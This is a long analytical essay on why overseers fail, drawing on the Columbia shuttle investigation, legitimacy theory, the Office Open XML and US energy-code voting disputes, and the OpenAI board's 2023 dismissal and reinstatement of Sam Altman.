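Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the launch footage, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military. Page's was the first of three requests, according to the accident board's account in Spaceflight Now. The board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Mission managers cancelled the effort, and nobody took the pictures. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

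Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. He said the board was "not quite so happy" with how NASA had made its decisions. Furniss, who reported the testimony, noted that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The crew might have had no way to repair the wing. But the pictures would have cost little, and a shuttle and seven lives were at stake, so even a small chance of a rescue would have justified taking them.

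The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to NASA's budget and management as well as to the foam. The shuttle programme had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. Managers were also working towards a fixed date for delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, and the board called this requirement "artificial". Every delayed shuttle flight held up the station, so managers who looked for problems risked missing their deadline. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, managers also came to accept components that fell short of their specifications because earlier flights had gone well.

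NASA had received a warning about this. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas escaped through a faulty joint in a booster rocket. A presidential commission found that the people who decided to launch would probably have refused if they had known all the facts. It called NASA's safety system "silent" and recommended a new safety office with "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency.

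NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. NASA also outsourced some of its safety oversight in the 1990s to save money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the silent safety programme and the schedule pressure had both returned by 2003. This failure belongs partly to the first check, since anyone who read the office's powers could have seen that it lacked the authority the commission wanted.

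### Who has to prove what

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA required "a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch". Normally, someone has to show that a launch is safe before it can go ahead. With the burden reversed, uncertainty favours launching, and an engineer with a strong suspicion but incomplete data loses the argument.

Columbia's engineers faced a similar demand after the foam strike. They had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would treat the damage as a serious danger, and their best evidence would have been the pictures they were requesting. Managers could turn down that request and still treat the lack of proof as reassurance.

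The managers' defence is that NASA could not investigate every worry, and that foam had struck shuttles before without destroying one. They also could not really refuse to proceed by default, because a shuttle in orbit has limited supplies and must eventually come down, while one on the launch pad can stay there. They could still have set a different standard of proof for each step. An engineer should need very strong grounds to cancel a mission, weaker grounds to delay one, and little more than a reasonable suspicion to get a photograph.

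The same distinction would help other overseers. A regulator that needs convincing evidence of danger before it can investigate will rarely find any. The FDIC had this problem at Washington Mutual.

### Estimating who really decides

An organisation chart doesn't show *E* and *e*, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom past decisions benefited, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and finding out whom others in the organisation seek favours from. The count can mislead, because subordinates may drop proposals they expect to be rejected.

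A practical way to start is to take an overseer's last twenty important decisions and find out four things about each:

- which facts the overseer collected or tested itself, and which it took from the applicant
- how many working days it had between receiving the complete evidence and the deadline
- whether the applicant changed anything after the review began, and when the overseer heard about it
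- what would have happened if the overseer had said nothing by the deadline

If the overseer tested the central safety claim in only four of the twenty, *E* is at most about 0.2, no matter how many pages it received. This estimate is rough but better than counting staff or meetings. It also works for outside evaluators of AI systems, who may see only what a company lets them see.

If the applicant's own decision-makers often sign without knowing the facts, as Teal did, demanding more documents from them will achieve little. The overseer needs to talk to the engineers who ran the tests, and those engineers need to be able to answer without risking their jobs.

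## Checking who will accept the decision and who can change the voters

Even when an overseer has secure powers, its own money and good evidence, people can fail to act on its decision. The fifth check is to work out whose cooperation the decision needs and which reasons those people would accept.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest. For example, airlines may support a strict safety inspector because nervous passengers buy fewer tickets. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the overseer or its decision is right, whether or not the audience gains by it. Cognitive legitimacy comes from people finding an overseer easy to understand or taking it for granted, as almost everyone at a football match does with the referee.

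An overseer can have one kind of legitimacy with one audience and none with another. Suppose a health inspector closes a dirty restaurant. The inspector has moral legitimacy with the customers, who think the closure is right, and pragmatic legitimacy with the competitor across the street, who is glad of the extra business. The inspector also has cognitive legitimacy with the locksmith, who routinely changes the locks when an inspector signs the form. The owner thinks the closure is unfair and ruinous, so the inspector has no legitimacy of any kind with him. The closure still works because only the locksmith has to cooperate.

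The three kinds of legitimacy probably fail in different ways. Pragmatic support lasts only as long as the interest behind it. Moral support can survive a loss to the supporter, but people disagree about what is right. Cognitive legitimacy is the easiest to rely on because people accept decisions without weighing them, and it seems to make up much of what Barnard called the zone of indifference. Outside that zone, the overseer needs another kind of support.

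### Reputation as a source of power

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) is a history of drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter argued that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the ultimate limits on it. That reputation differs among audiences such as patients, doctors, drug companies and members of Congress. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said the FDA's reputation with the public is compelling because people believe it "has kept them safe".

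An agency's reputation could give it power. A company that attacks an agency its own customers trust may damage itself, and a politician who overrules that agency will get the blame if something goes wrong. So the trust of one audience can restrain another that doesn't particularly like the regulator. The Federal Trade Commission had little such protection in its fight over children's advertising. Reputation could also constrain an agency, because one famous for caution will find it hard to admit that it has been too cautious.

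*Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called it superb history in many respects but less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. The effects of the FDA's reputation are also hard to separate from those of its legal authority, because drug companies would still need its approval even if everyone thought the agency was mediocre.

### Naming the audiences and their reasons

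In practice, this check is a list of everyone whose cooperation the decision needs, with a reason beside each name. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in a dam and orders the owner to lower the reservoir by two metres.

| Audience | What the inspector needs from them | A reason they might accept |
|---|---|---|
| The operators on duty | To open the gates tonight | The order came in the usual form from the usual office |
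| The dam's owner | Not to stall or appeal | A collapse would cost far more than the lost electricity |
| Farmers who use the water | Not to press for a reversal | The inspector set the same limit at other cracked dams |
| The minister | Not to overrule the order | Voters would blame whoever cancelled it |
| Independent engineers | To back the finding when reporters call | The measurements are public and the method is sound |

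The reason has to be one the audience would give, which may not be the one the overseer likes best. When the accounting board FASB told senators it had no mandate to consider jobs, accountants respected that reason but senators did not. If the only reason listed beside a name is "the law requires it", it is worth finding out, preferably by asking, whether that person has ever obeyed an expensive order for that reason alone. The reasons also have to be true and compatible with one another, since the farmers and the minister may well tell each other what they heard.

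A list like this is reliable only if the audiences stay the same. Opponents who fully accept an overseer's rules can still defeat the overseer by changing who votes or by moving the decision elsewhere.

### The two ballots on Office Open XML

Office Open XML is Microsoft's file format for word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, to make it an international standard. Approval mattered because efforts were under way to curb governments' use of proprietary formats for public documents, and ISO and IEC standards often gain legal force in participating countries (Directions on Microsoft, 2007). A rival format, OpenDocument, already had supporters.

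The format took the "fast track", which lets an approved industry body submit a finished standard for a vote. Microsoft gave its specification to Ecma International, an industry association. By the time Ecma approved it in December 2006, the specification was about 6,000 pages long. Ecma then submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. National standards bodies had five months to vote and comment. If the draft failed, they would meet to settle the comments and then have 30 days to change their votes.

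Approval required at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members of JTC 1 to be positive and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be negative. Abstentions did not count. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* quotes the September 2007 result, and ISO (2008) gives the result after the 30 days ended in March.

| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
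| Positive votes among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
| Negative votes among all national bodies | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

The first ballot was closer than it looks, because the format would have passed both tests if five participating members had switched from no to yes.

JTC 1 had gained participating members shortly before the vote. In *ooXML*, a message to fellow members of the Internet Society, Leenaars (2007) counted 14 votes against the format among the "original 30". By September there were 41 participating members and 15 of them voted no, so by this count only one of the 11 newcomers opposed it. Leenaars also wondered how many more countries would join before the February meeting. Each vote counted equally, so Ireland had as much say as India or China.

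It is hard to say whether the newcomers decided the outcome. They did not save the format in September. For March, suppose 32 participating members voted again, making the result 24 to 8, and ten newcomers voted for the format and one against. Without them the result would have been 14 to 7, exactly the two-thirds required, so the format might have passed anyway.

Critics also complained about recruitment inside the national bodies. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee sent a memo to two partner companies asking them to join the national committee and vote yes in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft said the employee had acted against company policy and that it withdrew the memo as soon as it found out. Sweden cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once, and its standards body later required members to take part in the work before voting.

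Google (2007) objected to the format itself. Its engineers thought reviewers had too little time for such a long specification, that undocumented features would stop other companies from implementing it, and that it depended on other proprietary Microsoft formats. These technical complaints could still be valid even though Google, IBM and Sun all had commercial reasons to dislike a Microsoft standard.

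eWeek's *Microsoft Loses, Spins Open XML Vote* (2007) reports that Microsoft described the September vote as a preliminary step and had high hopes for the next one. ISO's explanation for the reversal is innocent. National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments, Ecma proposed hundreds of changes in response, and ISO says these revisions persuaded enough countries to change their votes. The Czech body, for instance, moved from no to yes after reviewing the changes. But the five-day meeting in Geneva had time to discuss only about a fifth of the proposed changes, and delegates voted on the rest without discussion.

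The standards bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC reviewed the appeals and recommended that the two organisations' management boards drop them, arguing that the process had followed the rules and the national bodies had decided by voting (Groklaw, 2008). An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of each board's members to proceed. None got it, and ISO and IEC cleared the standard for publication on August 15, 2008 (*ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, 2008).

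Andrew Rens of the Shuttleworth Foundation told ITWeb that dismissing the appeals could well destroy ISO's credibility. The dismissal did not destroy it, but in September 2008 government technology representatives from six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use. In Suchman's terms, ISO had lost cognitive legitimacy with people who used to accept its standards without asking how it had made them. Microsoft also gave up having Ecma maintain the format, as Ecma had proposed. A JTC 1 subcommittee took over that job.

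### The American energy code

The International Code Council writes model building codes for the United States. These codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. The council revises its energy code every three years. Until 2021, anyone could propose a change and industry representatives sat on the drafting committees, but only government officials could vote on the final text.

Each proposal went to a committee hearing, then a public comment hearing, then an online vote by the officials. A proposal rejected at both hearings needed a two-thirds majority online. In late 2019 the officials approved 20 energy proposals that had failed at both hearings. The International Code Council's *Report on the Code Development Process* (2020) confirms that this had never happened before, though the rules allowed it.

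According to the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB, 2020), efficiency and environmental groups recruited voters here too, seeking out like-minded officials in environmental and sustainability departments, who "simply voted their party line". A coalition of efficiency groups also circulated a voting guide. The council counted 124 new governmental members, and *The 2021 Energy Code Is Final*, by NRDC, an environmental group that welcomed the result, reports four to five times as many votes as in earlier rounds. The efficiency groups saw this as democracy, while the builders saw it as packing the electorate.

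Council staff checked the voters and found them all eligible. Two new members had applied late, but their votes made no difference. In March 2020 a five-person committee unanimously certified the vote. One of the five was Craig Drumheller of the builders' association. Six months later he helped present the association's appeal against the result.

This was less inconsistent than it sounds, because the builders' appeal accepted that the council had followed "the letter" of its rules. *Staff Analysis Memo to Appeals Board* (Pfeiffer, 2020) quotes their argument that the outcome went against the rules' "spirit and intent". They wanted the council to discard the 20 results and let only officials who work with building codes vote in future. Pfeiffer, a senior member of the council's staff, replied that the bylaws defined who could vote, and that changing them would need the approval of the voting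 members, who included the people the builders wanted to exclude.

The International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report on the Impact of Online Voting* (2020) found no clear breach of procedure and recommended denying the appeal. The council's board of directors agreed in October, so the 20 changes stayed in the 2021 code.

The builders did better when they argued about the code's scope instead of its voters. They and two gas associations appealed against requirements to wire new homes for electric-car charging and to make new homes with gas appliances ready for electric replacements. The International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report on Scope and Intent* (2020) concluded that both requirements fell outside the code's stated purpose. The directors removed them, although the officials had approved them. The directors also removed two changes that conflicted with federal law on appliances.

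### Replacing the officials' vote

The appeals board had recommended that the builders lose, but it also suggested that the council could replace the energy code with a "standard", which the council develops under a different procedure. The directors proposed this in December 2020. Under the standards procedure, a committee makes the final decision and the thousands of officials have no direct vote.

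*ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code* (Boyce, 2021) reports more than 200 comments on the plan, over three quarters of them opposed. Boyce worked for an efficiency group, but the opponents also included the council's own sustainability members. Jeremy Williams, a Department of Energy official, said the department had no "comprehensive justification for why it's needed", according to Canary Media's *DOE, House Energy committee question proposed building energy code changes*. When members of Congress asked about the builders' influence, the International Code Council (2021) assured them on February 2, 2021, that government officials "exercise by far the most control in the process" and have the final vote on any change, but its directors took that vote away on March 3.

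They gave several reasons. Energy efficiency is technical and changes quickly, so it needs longer debate and more continuous revision than the old procedure allowed. The new committees would draw on nine interest groups, none with more than a third of the seats, so no single group could dominate. Government regulators would get a third. Broader agreement would also make states more willing to adopt the code.

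The last reason is the most persuasive, because a strict code saves no energy if nobody adopts it. About a third of states were still using the 2009 edition, or later editions they had amended in ways that affected efficiency. State legislatures also decide whether to accept a code, and builders can lobby them. The argument about debate is weaker, because the council could have lengthened the debate and kept the officials' vote at the end. The appeals board had suggested milder changes of this kind, such as reviewing the definition of a voter and making officials explain why they were overturning a hearing.

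The new procedure had both advantages and disadvantages for the builders. The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* had revealed that an undisclosed agreement guaranteed them four of the 11 voting seats on two code committees. The new procedure reserved no seats for any organisation and promised that each edition would save more energy than the last. But it also gave private interests a share of the final vote for the first time, as ENR's *International Code Council Approves Controversial Process Change* points out, and the directors chose the committee members.

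The directors also kept control of the code's scope, which later events suggest mattered at least as much as the voting. The new committees put requirements for electric appliances, rooftop solar power and car charging into the draft 2024 code. In March 2024 the directors ruled that these did not belong in the main part of the code, a decision S&P Global described as coming at the eleventh hour. So the directors had appointed a carefully balanced committee, and it lost much the same argument as the officials had in 2020.

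The directors have split the 2030 code in two. The New Buildings Institute's *The 2030 IECC* describes a base code with no car charging, renewable energy or carbon measures, and a second version that keeps most of the wider scope. State energy officials objected that the split bypasses the consensus process for several parts of the code (NASEO, 2026). In 2021 the Department of Energy had worried about losing the officials' votes, but by February 2026 it was raising concerns about consumer costs and choice instead. The International Code Council (2026) reassured it that the base code would contain no greenhouse gas requirements.

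### What following the rules protected

In both disputes, new voters joined lawfully, one side complained that the process was unfair, and reviewers concluded that it had followed the rules. That was enough to protect decisions the voters had already made. Four national bodies could not stop Office Open XML, and the builders could not remove the 20 efficiency changes by challenging who had voted.

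Following the rules gave much less protection to whoever would make the next decision. ISO's national bodies rejected a format in September and accepted it in March, partly because the rules gave its supporters a second chance and time to use it. In the American dispute, the officials lost their right to vote after winning the vote on the code. The directors didn't have to show that the officials had done anything wrong, because they could send the code through a different procedure. This counts as replacing the overseer under the definition used for overrides, even though most of the officials' last decision took effect.

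Neither case gives a clear way to tell honest participation from packing. Newcomers often have a real stake, and keeping them out would favour whoever got there first. One useful sign is whether newcomers do anything besides vote. Sweden applies this idea by requiring people to take part before they can vote, which targets packing without permanently excluding anyone.

An assessor should therefore add questions about the voters to the list of audiences. These questions apply equally where a law leaves technical details to standards committees, as the European Union's AI Act does.

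- Who can join the voters, and how late?
- Must they have done any of the work first?
- Who can change the definition of a voter?
- Who can narrow the subject of the vote or move it to another procedure, and do the present voters have to agree?

The International Code Council's board needed the members' approval to change the definition of a voter, but it could move the energy code to a procedure in which members had no vote without asking them.

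## Applying the checks to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's directors still had the votes to stand firm when they gave way, but the employees affected by their decision had threatened to leave. In the disputes over file formats and energy codes, by contrast, people got round an unwelcome vote by bringing in new voters or moving the decision elsewhere.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the public's benefit. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft became the largest investor and committed about $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still governed both organizations, and in November 2023 it had six members: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent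 directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that evening. GeekWire, which reconstructed the events from court filings, reports that Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday.

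The only reason OpenAI gave in its announcement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. It also said the board expected a seamless transition. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) named three senior researchers who left the same day. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that assessed potential risks from AI, so the board could not count on the support of even the safety staff. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

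On Saturday evening Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues and could be registered when the state office opened on Monday. That weekend OpenAI's directors also spoke with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles, which he could not name.

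On Sunday the board said that it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Murati had been working to bring Altman back, and their text messages suggest that she had rehired him. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join the Microsoft subsidiary, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

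Altman spent Tuesday, November 21, negotiating, and OpenAI announced his return as chief executive late that night. He did not regain his board seat at first. D'Angelo stayed as a director and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Within five days, the board had been overridden in three ways: its interim chief executive worked around its decision, pressure reversed it, and most of the directors who had made it lost their seats.

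### What the review and the trial added

As part of the settlement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but had rushed and had not warned important stakeholders, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the lawyers concluded the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company.

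The review's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" his removal is weak. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and hardly any conduct short of a crime would require it to. The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but readers of the review's summary cannot check the evidence behind its findings.

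More evidence came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, filed against OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the jury was only advisory, though the judge accepted its verdict. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

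The evidence is still valuable because several of those involved testified under oath and their private messages became public. But Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support his claims. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers.

The testimony shows that two of the company's most senior executives, Sutskever and Murati, supplied much of the case against Altman. This is the biggest change from how the dismissal looked in 2023, when it was easy to see it as a quarrel between cautious outsiders and a company that wanted to move fast. At the directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner told the court that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor,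 his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). The review had also found that the dismissal did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024).

The directors wanted a chief executive whose word they could rely on, and they could not oversee safety without one. They were not trying to stop a dangerous product, so the case is a slightly awkward example of a safety overseer losing.

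### The directors' legal powers

The directors would have found the first check encouraging. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), explains that usually only fellow directors or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose. No investor could remove OpenAI's directors, who chose their own successors.

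Microsoft also had legal rights. Under the 2019 investment agreement, investors who had contributed most of the money had to approve certain "major decisions", and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. These decisions included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution, but evidently not the dismissal of the chief executive. If the terms were still the same in 2023, Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic, the directors' most drastic alternative to taking Altman back.

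The board's power to dismiss Altman also depended on who the directors were, and it had been unusable until shortly before the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He got that majority after several directors left for unrelated reasons.

### How the employees' claim grew

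Murati's point of view suits the second check, since she had to run the company after the dismissal. On a scale from 0 to 3, the employees might have scored 1 on each attribute on Friday afternoon. A few important people had left and many others were angry, but the board had made a lawful decision and most of the staff had nothing to gain yet by rushing.

The employees' power rose first. It was perhaps a 2 by Saturday, because so many of them had promised Altman they would resign. It reached 3 on Sunday night, when Microsoft's offer gave them another place to work.

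Their urgency grew as the weekend went on. Every day without a settlement gave competitors more time to recruit. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis [Hassabis of Google DeepMind] or Elon [Musk]". Employees also had money at stake in a share sale that might collapse.

The last check is legitimacy, and the board greatly weakened its own. When the directors replaced Murati after two days, the letter's signatories could point out that the board had removed the person it had called "uniquely qualified" on Friday. The letter also accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, which the directors had a special duty to protect. Sutskever's signature then meant that one of the four people who had dismissed Altman now agreed with the staff. After that, the employees also deserved a 3 for legitimacy.

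The board's claim was legitimate throughout but never urgent. The directors could not point to anything terrible that would happen if Altman stayed another month. They would have been in a much better position if they had found a concealed danger in a product about to launch.

### Microsoft's offer and the share sale

On Friday, an employee who resigned in protest would have given up shares that could be worth a fortune. Microsoft's offer removed most of that cost. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire the team and match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Divided equally among 770 people, that is about $32 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports a higher ceiling of $29 billion. In the exit-threat calculation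 for a laboratory's staff, the outside offer had risen to nearly the value of staying.

The offer also made it easier for employees to act together, because they could expect to keep working for Altman with the same colleagues.

Microsoft had good reason to honour its offer to hire the team. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. He later told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). So Microsoft preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI, but would have paid a great deal to hire the team if that failed. Such an offer works very well as a threat because the company making it doesn't need to bluff, even though it hopes nobody will accept.

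The share sale also gave employees a reason to want Altman back. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, closing in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Many employees therefore stood to gain most by threatening to leave and then staying once Altman was back.

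OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's computers. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft apparently never had to mention this dependence.

The staff's threat to quit could only sway directors who cared whether they left, and some may not have. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". According to Sutskever, when the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. That answer isn't absurd for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to survive, though it sounds reckless. But the staff would have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company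 would be right, but that these were not among them. He later testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company.

### Evidence the board could not use

The fourth check covers evidence and time, and the board could have noticed its weaknesses here beforehand. It depended on Altman for information and often didn't get it. Toner and McCauley learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists other grounds for distrust. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman had also not told the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, or that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from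 it.

Incidents like these are a reasonable basis for losing trust in someone, but the memo was weaker evidence. Sutskever had relied on Murati for several of its accusations, including one about why Altman had left an earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator. Murati had heard that story from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo named other possible witnesses, but Sutskever did not speak to them and knew of no director who had. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

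The directors had a reason for keeping quiet. Sutskever thought if Altman found out about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", so Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email. An open investigation could easily have ended with Altman's allies back in control of the board.

Secrecy prevented the board from testing the accusations and from publishing evidence that would have exposed its sources. No outsider had set a deadline, and Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. Instead of dismissing Altman on the Friday, the board could at least have suspended him, announced an inquiry, and spent that day and the weekend interviewing people. Suspending him would have risked giving his supporters time to organise, but they organised anyway.

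### Who had to accept the dismissal

The directors needed the employees to keep working, Murati to lead them, and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computers. The board gave all three the same explanation, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, although each would have wanted a different reason to accept the decision. An employee might have accepted proof of serious dishonesty, while Microsoft would mainly have wanted to know that its products would keep running.

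Murati was the main source of the board's evidence, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner thought Murati was the one who could have legitimized the decision, by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it.

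Murati and the directors were each waiting for the other to make the decision legitimate. Murati is hard to blame, because the directors had given her less than a day's notice and seem not to have settled beforehand what she would say. They could have asked her on Thursday night whether she would stand in front of the staff the next day and defend the decision. If she had said no, they would have known that they weren't ready.

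Sutskever also misjudged the staff. He testified that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". Dismissing a popular founder was well outside what Barnard called the zone of indifference.

The new board also needed acceptance, and Altman sought it from Microsoft. On Tuesday he discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was a "strong, strong no". GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* reports Nadella's testimony that he objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and she joined the board in 2024. Summers got a seat even though Smith thought him "too risky". Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and legally it could have. When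 asked why none of his candidates had a background in safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation of these events. It builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies that begin with a social purpose tend to lose it. Suppose someone offers a high price for a clean company, intending to make more money by running it dirtily. A shareholder who would rather keep it clean sells anyway, because a single vote will hardly affect the result and the shareholder feels little responsibility for it. Directors who fear such an offer will make the company dirty themselves before anyone bids. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. The usual remedies give shareholders less power and the board more.

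OpenAI's founders guarded against shareholders about as thoroughly as anyone could, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these were the wrong people to guard against. OpenAI could not afford to pay for scarce talent and computing entirely in cash, so it gave employees and Microsoft a claim on its future profits. These "superstakeholders" want profit as shareholders do, and they can also bring the company to a halt.

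The first claim is about incentives. A salaried employee usually prefers a cautious company, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails, and most of the gains go to other people if it succeeds. Shares give her part of those gains. AI engineers also have little to fear from a failure, because they can easily find other work. The second claim is about leverage. An ordinary investor who is unhappy can sell and the company will carry on, but it can't operate without its engineers or its servers.

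The claim about leverage fits the evidence very well, but the claim about incentives is harder to establish. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares that weekend. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from its cloud business, not its capped share of the profits. A supplier in that position would have wanted OpenAI to keep going even if it owned none of the company. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes its account as speculation, and it appeared before most of the testimony did.

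If the argument is right, the remedy has to change how companies pay people. One option in the chapter is to give employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. Somebody would have to measure safety, though, and awards that pay out after three years would do little about dangers that take ten to appear. Another is to pay staff in cash raised by selling special bonds, which the company need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose. But few investors would buy enough of these bonds to fund an AI laboratory, and the chapter concludes that the drift may be inevitable.

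### Why the dismissal failed

Poor preparation explains a good deal of the board's failure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, by three specialists in corporate governance, says that several groups around the company seem not to have understood how much authority the nonprofit board had. The directors could have explained that authority before the conflict with almost no effort. They could also have secured Murati's support and had a permanent successor ready. However, Altman would probably have noticed thorough preparations, which weakens this explanation.

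The grounds for dismissal may have been too weak. Murati testified that her complaints were "completely management related", and many managers set people against one another. But the staff never saw the evidence that weekend, so they were reacting to its absence rather than rejecting it. No one knows whether they would have accepted the full memo, though some would surely have pointed out how much of it was hearsay.

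The employees could plausibly have acted out of loyalty rather than for money. They were promising Altman on Friday night that they would resign, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, and many believed the board was wrecking something valuable. But bringing Altman back was also the best way to rescue the share sale, so employees would have signed the same letter whether they were motivated by loyalty or money. Telling the two motives apart would require a case in which they conflicted.

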